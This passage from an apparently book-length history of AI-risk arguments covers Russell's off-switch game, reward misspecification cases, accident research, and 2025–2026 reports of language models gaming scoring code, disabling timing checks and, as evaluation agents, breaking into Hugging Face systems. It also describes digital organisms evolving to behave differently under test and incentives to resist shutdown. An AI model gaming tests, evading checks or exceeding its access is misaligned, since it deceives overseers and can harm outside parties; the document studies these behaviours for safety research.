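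Russell thought of a remedy on the Paris Metro, while listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* on the way to a choir rehearsal. It struck him that the purpose of AI was to improve the overall quality of human experience, and that a machine would not know what that was. Accounts differ about the date. Quanta Magazine gives 2014, and *AI and Uncertainty*, partly based on a later interview with Russell, specifies a winter evening in that year. But de Quetteville, in *Will AI rule the world?*, puts it "nearly 10 years" before his article. He describes General Sir Nick Carter as head of the British armed forces, a post Carter left in November 2021. If the article was written before then, the idea came in about 2012 or earlier.

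Early 2014 is much more likely than 2012, although 2012 is possible because Russell held two research chairs in Paris from 2012 to 2014, according to BBVA OpenMind. He was still living in Paris in April 2014, and Quanta Magazine reports that he discussed the idea with Bostrom a few months after he had it and then took it back to Berkeley at the end of his sabbatical. "Nearly 10 years" is also a loose phrase. The 2014 date puts the idea after the gallery talk, so Russell was already concerned when he began to develop his remedy on the Metro.

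Russell and Bostrom talked about inverse reinforcement learning at a meeting on AI governance at the German foreign ministry. There he realised that a machine unsure of what people value could use the method to find out. "That was where the two things came together," Russell said. Both ideas were his own, though he connected them while talking to Bostrom, one of the founding figures.

Russell's view of the subject had changed considerably by the fourth edition of his and Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They raised the problem in the opening chapter and told students that the field's usual approach was probably wrong in the long run.

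| Edition | Treatment of catastrophic risk | Relation to the two networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | A closing section with no firm conclusion | Neither institute existed yet |
| 2010 | The last and longest of six risks, near the end of the book | Cites Yudkowsky and Omohundro |
| 2020 | Part of the introduction, as the authors' own view | Cites Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Bostrom, and traces the concern to Turing and Butler |

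### The standard model and the case against it

Russell calls the usual approach to AI the standard model, in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. A satnav minimises travel time, for example, and a reinforcement learning system maximises its reward. Other fields use the same approach, with control engineers minimising a cost function and statisticians minimising an error. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) traces the idea from Aristotle, who thought that people deliberate about means and not ends, to the theorem about consistent preferences that Omohundro also used.

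He thinks the mistake came from applying a definition of human intelligence to machines. People are intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives. This works for people because the objectives are their own. A machine has only the objectives that someone gives it, so greater intelligence of this kind helps people only if they have chosen the right ones. Russell's case that they generally won't comes down to three claims:

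1. People cannot specify their objectives completely and correctly.
2. A machine that optimises an incomplete objective will tend to exploit whatever the objective leaves out.
3. The more capable the machine, the worse the result.

Russell illustrates the difficulty of specifying objectives with King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. Midas got exactly what he asked for, so his food, drink and family turned to gold, and he died miserable and starving. He had not thought to mention food because a human listener would have known he wanted to eat.

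People rely on this shared background all the time. In *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines* (Andersen), an interview from the early 2020s, Russell gives the example of a passenger who asks a taxi driver to take her to the airport without adding that he should avoid hitting pedestrians. Adding such conditions for a machine is hard because they conflict. A self-driving car with safety as its strict goal would never leave the garage, since every road carries some risk. Its designers must decide how much risk, discomfort and annoyance to other drivers to accept for a faster journey, which is hard to settle in advance.

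Russell argues in his slides that the best plan for an incomplete objective often pushes the missing elements to extreme values. Suppose that a program divides 100 units of water between a farm and a river, and its objective counts only the harvest. If every extra unit helps the crops a little, the best plan leaves the river dry. The objective doesn't reward harming the river, but water left there adds nothing to the harvest. If the crops could use only 60 units, the river might keep the other 40, so an incomplete objective doesn't always lead to an extreme result. The danger is greatest when the objective has no natural limit and the things it omits use the same resources.

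Rules against particular harms may only lead a machine to cause different ones. In Carroll's 2020 interview, *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, Russell imagines someone asking a powerful system to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level. The simplest way to do this is to get rid of people. If its owner forbids killing, the system could instead run a social media campaign for decades to convince everyone that having children is immoral. Russell compares such rules to tax law. He says legislators have been trying to write it for 6,000 years, and people who don't want to pay still find ways around it.

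The claim about capability is that a more capable machine has more ways to achieve its objective, including harmful ones. A chess program that can reason only about the board can do no harm beyond beating its opponent. Russell and Norvig point out that a more capable program with the same objective might blackmail its opponent, bribe the audience to make noise while the opponent is thinking, or seize extra computing power. A very capable machine might also understand what its designers intended, but under the standard model it would still pursue the objective they actually gave it. Russell and Norvig add that researchers can reset a faulty system and try again in a laboratory, but not after they have released it into the world.

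These claims cover most of the four-premise argument. The possibility that machines will surpass people comes from what the 2020 edition calls the gorilla problem. Gorillas have essentially no control over their future because a related species became more intelligent, and people could end up in the same position. Instrumental convergence follows from the standard model, since a machine that has been switched off usually cannot achieve its fixed objective.

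Russell's main real-world example is social media. In *Human Compatible*, he argues that companies told their algorithms to maximise clicks, and that the algorithms learned to change users' preferences to make their clicks easier to predict. People with extreme political views are more predictable, he says, so the algorithms pushed users towards extremes. The example fits his argument well, but the evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the book suggests. Quanta Magazine describes users and researchers who saw YouTube recommend ever more extreme videos, but that could also happen if the algorithm only learned which videos already attracted people. In the interview with Andersen, Russell called his account "one explanation" and said he was sure many other things were going on.

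Language models fit the standard model less neatly than chess programs do. Developers train them to imitate human text, and nobody writes down an objective for how the model should behave in the world. Russell told CNN (2023) that the people who wrote the text had purposes, so a model that imitates them will naturally end up with similar goals. He also said that nobody knows whether these systems have internal goals. This worry differs from the one about Midas. A year earlier, in *If We Succeed*, Russell had written that the dangerous objectives would be ones people had put in themselves.

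In 2020 Russell told Carroll that he expected human-level AI towards the end of the century, later than most AI researchers did, and that it would take about half a dozen more breakthroughs. He still thought it reasonable to prepare already, as people would for an asteroid due in sixty years. Breakthroughs can also come without warning. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and within a day Leo Szilard had worked out how a nuclear chain reaction could do it. By 2023 Russell was more pessimistic, and told Time it now seemed much more likely that general-purpose AI would arrive before anyone had worked out how to make it safe.

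### A machine that is unsure of its objective

Russell's remedy is to build machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but which start out uncertain what those preferences are. The machines learn about these preferences from human behaviour, including choices, requests and commands. If such a machine found a solution to climate change that would turn the oceans to acid, it would have a reason to ask before acting, because it would be uncertain how much people care about the oceans.

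With Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, Russell formalised this in 2016 as an "assistance game". A person and a robot both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward and revises them as it watches the person. Unlike in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the person knows that the robot is there and can try to teach it.

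The same group's "off-switch game" (2017) tests whether a robot of this kind would let someone switch it off. In Quanta Magazine's version, a robot named Robbie can book an expensive hotel room for a woman named Harriet. Robbie estimates that the booking's value to her could be anywhere from −40 to +60. It can book at once, switch itself off, or ask Harriet, who will either let it go ahead or switch it off. If all values in the range are equally likely and Harriet knows what she wants, the three options compare as follows.

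| Robbie's choice | Calculation | Average benefit to Harriet |
|---|---|---|
| Book at once | Midpoint of −40 and +60 | 10 |
| Switch itself off | Nothing happens | 0 |
| Let Harriet decide | 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 | 18 |

Sixty per cent of the range is above zero, so there is a 60% chance that Harriet would benefit, by 30 on average. In the other 40% of cases she switches Robbie off and gets zero, when the booking would have left her 20 worse off on average. Avoiding that loss is worth 0.4 × 20, or 8, which is the difference between 18 and 10.

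The result does not depend on these numbers. If *U* is the benefit of an action, letting a well-informed person decide is worth the average of max(*U*, 0). That is never less than the average of *U*, the value of acting at once, or zero, the value of switching off. So Robbie never does worse by asking, and it does better whenever the action could either help or harm.

Unlike Omohundro's chess-playing robot, Robbie has a reason to allow a shutdown, because Harriet will use the switch only when that is better for her. This also avoids the difficulty Armstrong, Yudkowsky and their co-authors had found with assigning a value to pressing the off switch itself. In Russell's game, pressing the switch has no value of its own but gives Robbie evidence about what Harriet wants.

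Uncertainty alone would not be enough. If Robbie has no way to ask, it books the room however unsure it is, because 10 is better than 0. Russell likewise argues in *If We Succeed* that a machine that can get no more evidence about the objective may as well treat its average guess as a fixed objective, as in the standard model. Machines of the new kind act differently only because they can keep learning from people while they work.

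### When deferring stops paying

The most important objection to this remedy follows from the same arithmetic. As Robbie learns more about Harriet, the range of possible benefits narrows, and Robbie has less to gain by asking her.

| Possible benefit | Act at once | Let Harriet decide | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to +60 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to +30 | 10 | 11.25 | 1.25 |
| +5 to +15 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

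When the range is +5 to +15, Robbie expects Harriet to say yes whatever the exact value, so asking gains nothing. If asking wastes even one point's worth of her time, Robbie does better not to ask. Russell and Norvig accept this, writing that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off "if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective". The danger is a machine that has become certain and is wrong. If the booking's actual value to Harriet is -30, but Robbie has ruled that out, Robbie will go ahead, just as a machine with a badly chosen fixed objective would.

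Human error weakens the incentive too. Suppose Harriet makes the wrong choice a fraction *p* of the time. When she is wrong about a good booking, she stops it and gets nothing. When she is wrong about a bad one, she lets it through and, with the original range, loses 20 on average. Asking her is then worth 18 − 26*p*, which falls below 10 once she is wrong more than about 31% of the time. With the range of −10 to +30, the value of asking falls below 10 once she is wrong more than 10% of the time. So the more Robbie knows about her preferences, the fewer mistakes she has to make before overruling her has the higher expected value. A machine much more capable than people might find that they make a great many mistakes.

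In *AI and Uncertainty*, Russell answers the point about certainty by arguing that a machine will always be uncertain about human objectives. People are not born with fixed preferences, and their preferences change over their lives, so a machine can never finish learning them. Designers can start the machine with a broad range of possible preferences so that it does not rule out anything a person might care about.

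This is a good reply for drastic actions. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that an action would leave Harriet 10,000 points worse off. Avoiding that loss is still worth 10 points on average, so Robbie has a strong reason to ask even though it is 99.9% sure the action is safe. But the reply depends on the machine having considered the right possibilities. Russell lists how to set a machine's initial uncertainty as an open question, and his proof that such a machine will not leave people worse off needs assumptions about that uncertainty. Designers therefore still have to get the initial uncertainty right, even though they no longer have to write down the correct objective.

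That uncertainty also explains an apparent conflict in Russell's statements. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he said that a machine that got the basics of human values right could not be very harmful, even if it missed "some bits and pieces left in the corners". In his slides, however, he warns that missing elements often go to extremes. Both can be true if the machine treats its picture of human values as incomplete and is therefore careful with what it has not yet understood. It would have no reason for that care if it took the picture to be complete.

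Russell describes the problem of human error as unsolved and proposes a programme of research on it. If a chess player makes a mistake and loses, a machine that assumes people are perfectly rational would conclude that he wanted to lose. To avoid this, the machine needs a good account of how people actually think, including how they pursue long-term plans through smaller tasks, a subject Russell worked on long before he worried about AI. He also recognises that a machine might learn to please people by gradually changing what they want, which is his complaint about social media.

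Support for the remedy comes mostly from proofs about simple games, but also from a few experiments. In one, self-driving cars at a four-way stop began to reverse a few inches to show other drivers that they could go first, although nobody had programmed them to. Russell told Andersen that he thought this happened in simulation at first.

### How much Russell owes to the networks

Russell took the question from a novel in the 1980s and published it in 1995, before the Singularity Institute or FHI existed. His answer in 1995 was undecided, so it did not yet amount to concern. By 2013 he was alarmed, at least three years after he and Norvig had cited Yudkowsky. Russell's account neither shows nor rules out that reading Yudkowsky changed his mind. His concern therefore cannot be treated as fully independent of the two networks, although he was asking the right question earlier than almost anyone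 else in the field.

Russell's reasons for concern are more independent of the rationalist and Oxford networks than the timing of his concern is. His case against fixed objectives uses examples and methods from control engineering, economics and his own research, and anyone who builds AI systems can check it. He invented inverse reinforcement learning, the main tool of his remedy, in 1998. Wiener may have influenced him less at the start than *Human Compatible* suggests. Russell's slides from around 2014 rely on Good, King Midas and the paperclip example and do not mention Wiener. He may have found Wiener's sentence later and recognised his own point in it.

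Of Russell's premises, the one about control draws most on the networks. In his slides, he argues for instrumental convergence using the same subgoals Omohundro had listed. He could have worked out this idea from the standard model, and Minsky had come close to it. But Russell had cited Omohundro by 2010, so his agreement on this point adds less than an independent discovery would.

Russell's funding came from outside the rationalist and Oxford networks until after he had gone public with his concern. He had been a Berkeley professor since the 1980s, and the French national research agency funded one of his two Paris chairs. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism that now calls itself Coefficient Giving, provided $5.6 million for it, according to Longterm Wiki's *Stuart Russell*, a secondary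 source. Russell had already published his view in 2014, so the grant cannot explain it, but it probably did affect how much research followed and how many students and colleagues worked on assistance games. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from advanced technology, also hosts a research proposal for extending inverse reinforcement learning in the same way.

Russell has in turn become a source for other experts. Judea Pearl, whose work on probability reshaped AI in the 1980s, wrote in an endorsement of *Human Compatible* that the book had made him "a convert". He contrasted Russell, as a leading authority on AI, with "outside alarmists and futurists". Yoshua Bengio also praised the book. Pearl's agreement is some evidence for the argument, since he could judge it better than most readers, but it is much weaker evidence than if he had reached the argument independently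 instead of getting it from Russell.

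## Machine-learning engineers: faulty rewards and accident research

Russell's argument against fixed objectives, best known for the example of King Midas, describes a problem that people who train AI systems have met at work. Some of the clearest cases of reward misspecification, the fault in Wiener's bottle factory, date from the 1990s, before MIRI or FHI existed. A group of engineers turned such faults into a widely read research agenda only in 2016, and some of them had close ties to the two networks.

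### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm of the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a distant goal. The program had to learn to balance and steer at the same time. At first it steered at random and fell over long before reaching the goal, so a reward for arriving would have taught it almost nothing. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore gave it small rewards along the way. They took this technique, called shaping, from behavioural psychology, where an animal trainer rewards rough attempts at a difficult trick before expecting the whole trick.

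In their first experiments they rewarded the program for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote their report that the bicycle rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Suppose that the bicycle earns 1 point for each step towards the goal and loses none for each step away. If a lap takes 120 steps and half of them lead towards the goal, every lap earns 60 points. A direct ride of 500 steps earns 500 points, so the circling bicycle is ahead by the end of its ninth lap and can go on earning for as long as the simulation runs. A prize of 1,000 points for arriving only delays its lead until the end of the 26th lap. The fault in Copenhagen was in the reward, since the learning method worked correctly and found behaviour that earned a lot of it.

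A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe to add. The third author is Stuart Russell, who did not become alarmed about AI for more than another decade. In their method, the designer gives every position *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which is higher nearer the goal. The bonus for moving from *s* to *s*′ is the change in potential, Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*), so a step back loses exactly what the step forward gained. If the bicycle goes from A to B to C and back to A, its bonuses add up to

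[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0.

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the bonuses around a loop of any length sum to zero. On a route that ends at the goal, everything cancels except Φ(goal) − Φ(start), which is the same for every route, so the bonuses can't change which route is best.

In Klassen's example, every step subtracts 1 point and arriving adds 100. A designer could add a flat bonus of 3 for each step forward, or use a potential that rises by 3 with each step.

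| Move | No bonus | Flat bonus | Change in potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step forward | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| One step back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Forward and back again | −2 | +1 | −2 |

Each trip back and forth earns a point under the flat bonus, and can be repeated forever, but loses 2 points under the potential, as it did with no bonus.

Many learning systems also discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ slightly below 1 for each step of delay. The safe bonus is then γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*). Over an endless run, its discounted total is −Φ(start) whatever the program does. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of bonus may lead the program to worse behaviour, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

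The proof ensures only that a designer's hints do not distort the main reward. It doesn't help if the main reward is wrong. If someone puts the goal marker in the wrong place, a program with perfectly designed hints will still ride the bicycle there efficiently.

### Falling towers and sleeping programs

Many similar cases come from digital evolution, in which a computer copies designs or programs with random changes and keeps the ones that score best on a "fitness function". Researchers mostly told these stories to one another at conferences, for laughs, and published few of them. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, asked for examples on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and printed 32 stories, including these:

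- In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, and scored them on their average speed over ten seconds. They grew tall and rigid and fell over, which was fast enough.
- GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software, had to fix a sorting program. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order.
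- In another experiment GenProg's candidates had to match correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test then gave full marks to that candidate and all its rivals.
- In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. The best solutions applied a force so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and the simulator recorded it as zero, a wonderfully gentle landing.

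In the most worrying of the stories, Charles Ofria, at Michigan State University, wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so that he could study something else. He measured each mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and removed any mutant that was faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then rose again. The organisms had evolved not to copy themselves when they received the inputs used in the test, so the test no longer detected the faster mutants.

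Ofria then gave the test the same inputs as the normal environment. The organisms evolved to randomly skip the tasks that sped up their copying some of the time. One that did the tasks half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still copy itself faster afterwards. He solved the problem only when he dropped the separate test and tracked copying rates in the normal environment, removing any line that outpaced its ancestors.

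Only the organisms that happened to stop copying during the test survived it. No organism in this experiment could plan or knew there was a test, so selection alone can produce a system that behaves well under test and differently in use.

A collection of the best stories can't show how often such faults occur, because it leaves out the thousands of runs that went as planned. But Lehman and colleagues think misspecified fitness functions are probably the most common source of surprises in digital evolution. Their stories also come from dozens of researchers working on unrelated problems, so a few careless programmers can't account for them all. The faults were usually easy to fix once noticed. In one exception, physicists were looking for new low-energy arrangements of carbon, and the algorithm put all the atoms in the same place. After the physicists corrected their model, the algorithm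 produced results that violated a different law of physics, and they ended the collaboration.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known case, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are meant to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress round the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

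DeepMind (2020) later described the targets as a shaping reward that was not derived from a potential function. By that account, the boat's reward had the same fault as the bicycle's, seventeen years after Ng and his colleagues had proved how to avoid it. But the OpenAI team had not designed the bonus. They used the game's score and assumed that it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. People can apply the theorem only if they have noticed that their reward contains a bonus.

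### Accidents as a research subject

Six months before the post about the boat, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and four colleagues, 2016) had proposed a systematic way to study such faults. It defines an accident as a case where a designer has a task in mind but the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. It divides the subject into five problems and illustrates each with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

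| Problem | What the robot might do | Earlier work cited |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it | An informal piece on "reduced impact" by Stuart Armstrong of FHI |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its camera so that it sees no mess | Digital evolution, online advertising, theory of reward tampering |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out something valuable because nobody has time to check every item | An informal essay by one of the authors |
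| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket | Reinforcement learning and control engineering |
| Distributional shift | Use habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous | Statistics, econometrics, speech recognition |

The problems differ in where the mistake occurs. With side effects and reward hacking, the designer has written down the wrong objective. Oversight is a problem when the designer could recognise good work but can't check it often enough. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift can cause harm even if the objective is correct, because the system learns by trial and error or from examples that don't match the conditions in which people use it.

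Amodei and colleagues argue that bad objectives have general causes, which affect even competent designers. One is that designers can reward a system only for what they can measure. Another is Goodhart's law, an idea from economics that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. For example, a cleaning robot normally uses more bleach the more it cleans, so bleach use seems a good measure of its work. But if the designer rewards the robot for using bleach, it can pour the bottle down the drain.

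"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the word "accident" deliberately. Public discussion had concentrated on superintelligent agents with the wrong objective, for which the paper cites Bostrom's book. The paper argues that discussing accidents doesn't require such extreme scenarios, and that invoking them leads to imprecise speculation. It gives more ordinary reasons to expect the problems to grow: reinforcement learning was becoming more common, systems were working in more complicated environments, and people were handing over more control. A speech recogniser can do little harm because it only produces text, but a system that runs an industrial process may cause damage before anyone can intervene. The paper calls small accidents "a very concrete threat" and says the risk of larger ones is harder to judge.

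Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, updated the agenda for larger models. They named four areas:

- robustness, so that systems withstand rare events and deliberate attacks;
- monitoring, so that people can detect misuse and unexpected abilities;
- alignment;
- systemic safety, which includes using machine learning to defend against cyberattacks.

Two of the four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had co-written the 2016 paper, so this paper continues the same agenda rather than arriving at it independently.

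The newer paper is more openly concerned with "long-term and long-tail risks", but it argues for starting early with examples from ordinary engineering, none of which requires a machine smarter than people. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report for the US Department of Defense which found that engineers make about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in development. The internet's designers did not plan for security, and decades of patches have not fully made up for it. Competition can also make systems less safe. Boeing took shortcuts on the 737 MAX to keep up with a rival, and 346 people died in two crashes within five months.

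### Hazards in whole systems

Safety engineers in fields such as aviation had studied accidents involving software for decades before 2016. In their discipline, system safety, they study a machine together with the people and organisations around it. Nancy Leveson, one of its pioneers, defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to an accident if the conditions around it are bad enough. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies her lessons to AI, beginning with the claim that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. The boat-racing agent illustrates why reliability is not sufficient, because it hit the same three targets very reliably.

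A fatal crash shows why it matters to study the car and driver together. On 7 May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a lorry crossing a Florida highway, and the car's driver, Joshua Brown, died. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the white trailer against the bright sky. US accident investigators found that the system could not identify a crossing lorry and that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. A better camera might have prevented this crash, but drivers would still have relied too much on a system that could miss other hazards.

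System safety also has a more general test. Whoever or whatever controls a process needs a goal that includes the safety limits, the power to act, a way to observe what is happening, and an accurate model of the process. Faulty rewards are flaws in the goal. Wiener's man beside the off switch has the power to act but can't observe enough.

Dobbe criticises the 2016 agenda for concentrating on the objective, the data and the model, and paying too little attention to how people use the resulting system. A program that predicts crime, for instance, might pass a mathematical test of fairness. But if police already patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, they will still make more arrests there, and those arrests will become the data for the next version. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), which Dobbe wrote with Deborah Raji and first presented in 2020, compares three of the 2016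 problems with real cases and finds similar gaps.

Hendrycks and colleagues, who support the agenda, raise a criticism of their own. They point out that safety methods for electrical and mechanical equipment did not work well for software, and they expect software methods to work badly for machine learning. Programmers write the rules of an ordinary program, but a neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers that nobody can read as rules. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) repeats the argument, citing them.

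The two criticisms are compatible. Under Leveson's test, safe control requires an accurate model of how the AI system will behave, and engineers do not have one for a large neural network. System safety explains why lacking such a model is dangerous, and the machine-learning agenda includes research that might provide one.

Concern about AI in the field of system safety arose independently of the rationalist and Oxford networks, but it mostly differs from theirs. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, because engineers can design safety only into a whole system, not into a model alone. He worries about the climate, inequality, attacks on democracy, and people whom public authorities treat unjustly, such as the more than 26,000 Dutch families wrongly accused of childcare benefits fraud. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which looks for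 lessons for AI in past disasters, also draws on Leveson. A person could accept all of this and still think human extinction by AI very unlikely.

### The 2016 authors and the two networks

The observations behind the accident research agenda do not depend on the rationalist or Oxford networks. The reports of Sims's falling creatures and the circling bicycle date from 1994 and 1998, and Ng, Harada and Russell published their proof in 1999. The boat case is later, and one of the people who reported it had links to the Oxford network, but anyone with the game and a learning program can check the result.

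The research agenda in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" has some links to the Oxford and rationalist networks. Amodei and colleagues describe FHI and MIRI as part of a "futurist community" whose work was more philosophical than their own and had mostly not dealt with modern machine learning, but they also credit that work. They cite Armstrong on side effects and say that MIRI had studied several problems they discuss, such as an agent tampering with the source of its own reward. They thank Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, and Holden Karnofsky, Nick Beckstead and Daniel Dewey of the funder Open Philanthropy. Beckstead and Dewey had both worked at FHI. The individual authors' ties to these networks vary considerably.

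| Author | Post in 2016 | Ties to the networks |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Google Brain | Technical adviser to Open Philanthropy by March 2017, when he shared a house with Karnofsky |
| Chris Olah | Google Brain | None recorded in the paper beyond the joint thanks |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Stanford University | Had written posts on LessWrong |
| Paul Christiano | UC Berkeley | Wrote a paper with Yudkowsky in 2013; also an adviser to Open Philanthropy and in the same house by March 2017 |
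| John Schulman | OpenAI | None recorded in the paper beyond the joint thanks |
| Dan Mané | Google Brain | None recorded in the paper beyond the joint thanks |

Open Philanthropy disclosed the advisory roles and the shared house when it made a grant to OpenAI, where Amodei and Christiano were by then working. The disclosure came nine months after the paper, so it does not show when the relationships began. The paper's thanks to Karnofsky show that he was discussing the work with its authors before publication.

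Christiano has the clearest connection to the rationalist and Oxford networks. The section on oversight draws heavily on one of his informal essays, and his and Steinhardt's earlier writing on safety inspired other parts, according to the paper. The Future of Life Institute supported his work with a grant from a programme funded mostly by Elon Musk, who had publicly praised *Superintelligence*. The other authors worked for Google, OpenAI and Stanford, and the paper lists no outside grant for them.

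Some of the paper's reasons nevertheless come from its authors' engineering work. Amodei had helped to build a speech recogniser, and one of the authors had found that training such a system on several kinds of recording made it work better on new kinds. Speech systems also tend to be overconfident when they make mistakes with noise or unfamiliar accents, an everyday example of distributional shift. It seems that the evidence came from engineering, but that the networks had a good deal of influence on the decision to treat five separate faults as one subject and on the expectation that this subject would become much more important.

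### From a faulty reward to a catastrophe

Reward misspecification is direct evidence for one premise of the argument for catastrophe, that a machine's objectives may differ from what people want. A boat that circles a lagoon gives no support to the rest. For the same kind of fault to end in catastrophe, four more things would have to be true:

1. The system can affect the world on a large scale.
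2. The best way to get a high score involves resisting correction or taking control of resources.
3. Nobody notices in time, or people notice but can't stop it.
4. The damage is beyond repair.

Many engineers don't take these further steps because their own experience suggests the opposite. They noticed the falling creatures as soon as they watched them, and fixing the measure took an afternoon. Amodei and colleagues accept that such faults may never appear in simple systems, or that engineers can correct them without much harm. An advertising program with a broken objective loses money until someone replaces it. Companies also have a commercial reason to fix products that do the wrong thing. On this view, a more powerful system would need more careful testing, but it would go through the same cycle of failure and repair.

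Engineers' experience of fixing faults is good evidence that their methods work, as long as failures stay small and visible. If testing catches 99 of every 100 faults, a team that deals with 1,000 faults will release ten. If each of those takes a day to fix, the team will rightly think its methods are good. But the same methods would be reckless if a single fault could do permanent damage. The engineer and the pessimist could agree on every number except how much damage the worst fault could do, and nobody can learn that from a record of small faults.

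The 2016 paper does connect faulty rewards to control. Every reward is computed somewhere, in a sensor or a program, and an agent with a wide enough range of actions could tamper with it. If a person gives the reward, the agent has an incentive "to coerce or harm them in order to get reward". No early case in Lehman's collection went that far, although the deleted answer files are a small example of tampering. The paper supports this argument by citing theoretical work, some of it by Dewey, rather than an observed accident. This part of the agenda comes closest to catastrophe, and it is among the parts that depend most on the networks and least on engineering experience.

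### Cheating by AI systems in 2025 and 2026

Newer evidence comes from large language models, which companies train to follow instructions, not just to win one game. In June 2025 METR, a research organisation in California that measures what AI systems can do, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. In one test, OpenAI's o3 had to make a program run faster. It searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled the part of the test that measured time. METR found cheating in about 30% of o3's attempts at one set of research tasks, but in under 1% at a larger set of software tasks. This may be partly because the model could see the scoring code in the research tasks.

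These cases show that a model can describe what people want and still do something else, as Russell and Norvig had expected. The bicycle program had no representation of what its designers wanted, so an optimist could hope that a more capable system would understand their wishes and act on them. When METR asked o3 afterwards whether a solution like these matched the user's intentions, it answered no all ten times. Those answers don't establish what o3 represented internally while it was cheating, because a model's account of its own behaviour is not always reliable.

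In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. This is evidence for the second condition above, because the agents gained access to other people's computers as a step towards another goal. It is also evidence that a fault in a test can do harm outside the test. But the agents had been set a task that involved hacking, so their behaviour is weaker evidence of how a system with an ordinary job would act. The damage was also not permanent, and the premise about irreversibility remains a matter of argument.

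Developers reward models for passing automatic tests, and some models learn to fool the tests. Developers can penalise the cheating they find, so an engineer can still argue that it is a training fault like any other. Penalties will work well if developers detect nearly all the cheating, but if they miss a good deal, they may select for models whose cheating is harder to see. Ofria tried much the same approach with his organisms. His first correction removed the ones that failed a better test, but the survivors passed it part of the time and went on copying themselves faster.

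METR's reports are not entirely independent of the earlier agenda. The organisation began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, so people with ties to the networks had some influence on what it looked for. The results are still new evidence, because o3 could have done the tasks honestly and other researchers with access to the model could repeat the tests.

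## Douglas Hofstadter: a theory of mind under pressure

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, became alarmed about how much machines can do because one program after another did things he had expected to be centuries away. He says very little about machines' goals, which are the subject of the engineers' evidence, so his case shows how far a view about intelligence alone can lead someone towards the argument for catastrophe.

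### Why human-level machines seemed far away

Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) won a Pulitzer Prize and drew many young readers into AI. Its subject is how a physical object can have a self. In a 2023 podcast interview, Kim's *Doug Hofstadter*, he traced this interest partly to his youngest sister, Molly, who had brain damage. When he read a book about the brain that his parents had bought, it struck him that a lump of matter produces everything people think and feel.

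His answer draws on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in about 1930. Gödel worked with a mathematical system that the philosophers Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had designed to exclude self-reference. He gave every formula in the system a code number, so that a statement about numbers could also be a statement about formulas. He then constructed a statement that, when decoded, asserts that it has no proof in the system.

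Hofstadter thinks something similar happens in a brain. It is cells and chemistry at one level, but at another its patterns of activity stand for things in the world, including the person whose brain it is. He calls such a structure a "strange loop", and Horgan, in *The Cognitive Scientist*, describes it as the idea that connects all of Hofstadter's work.

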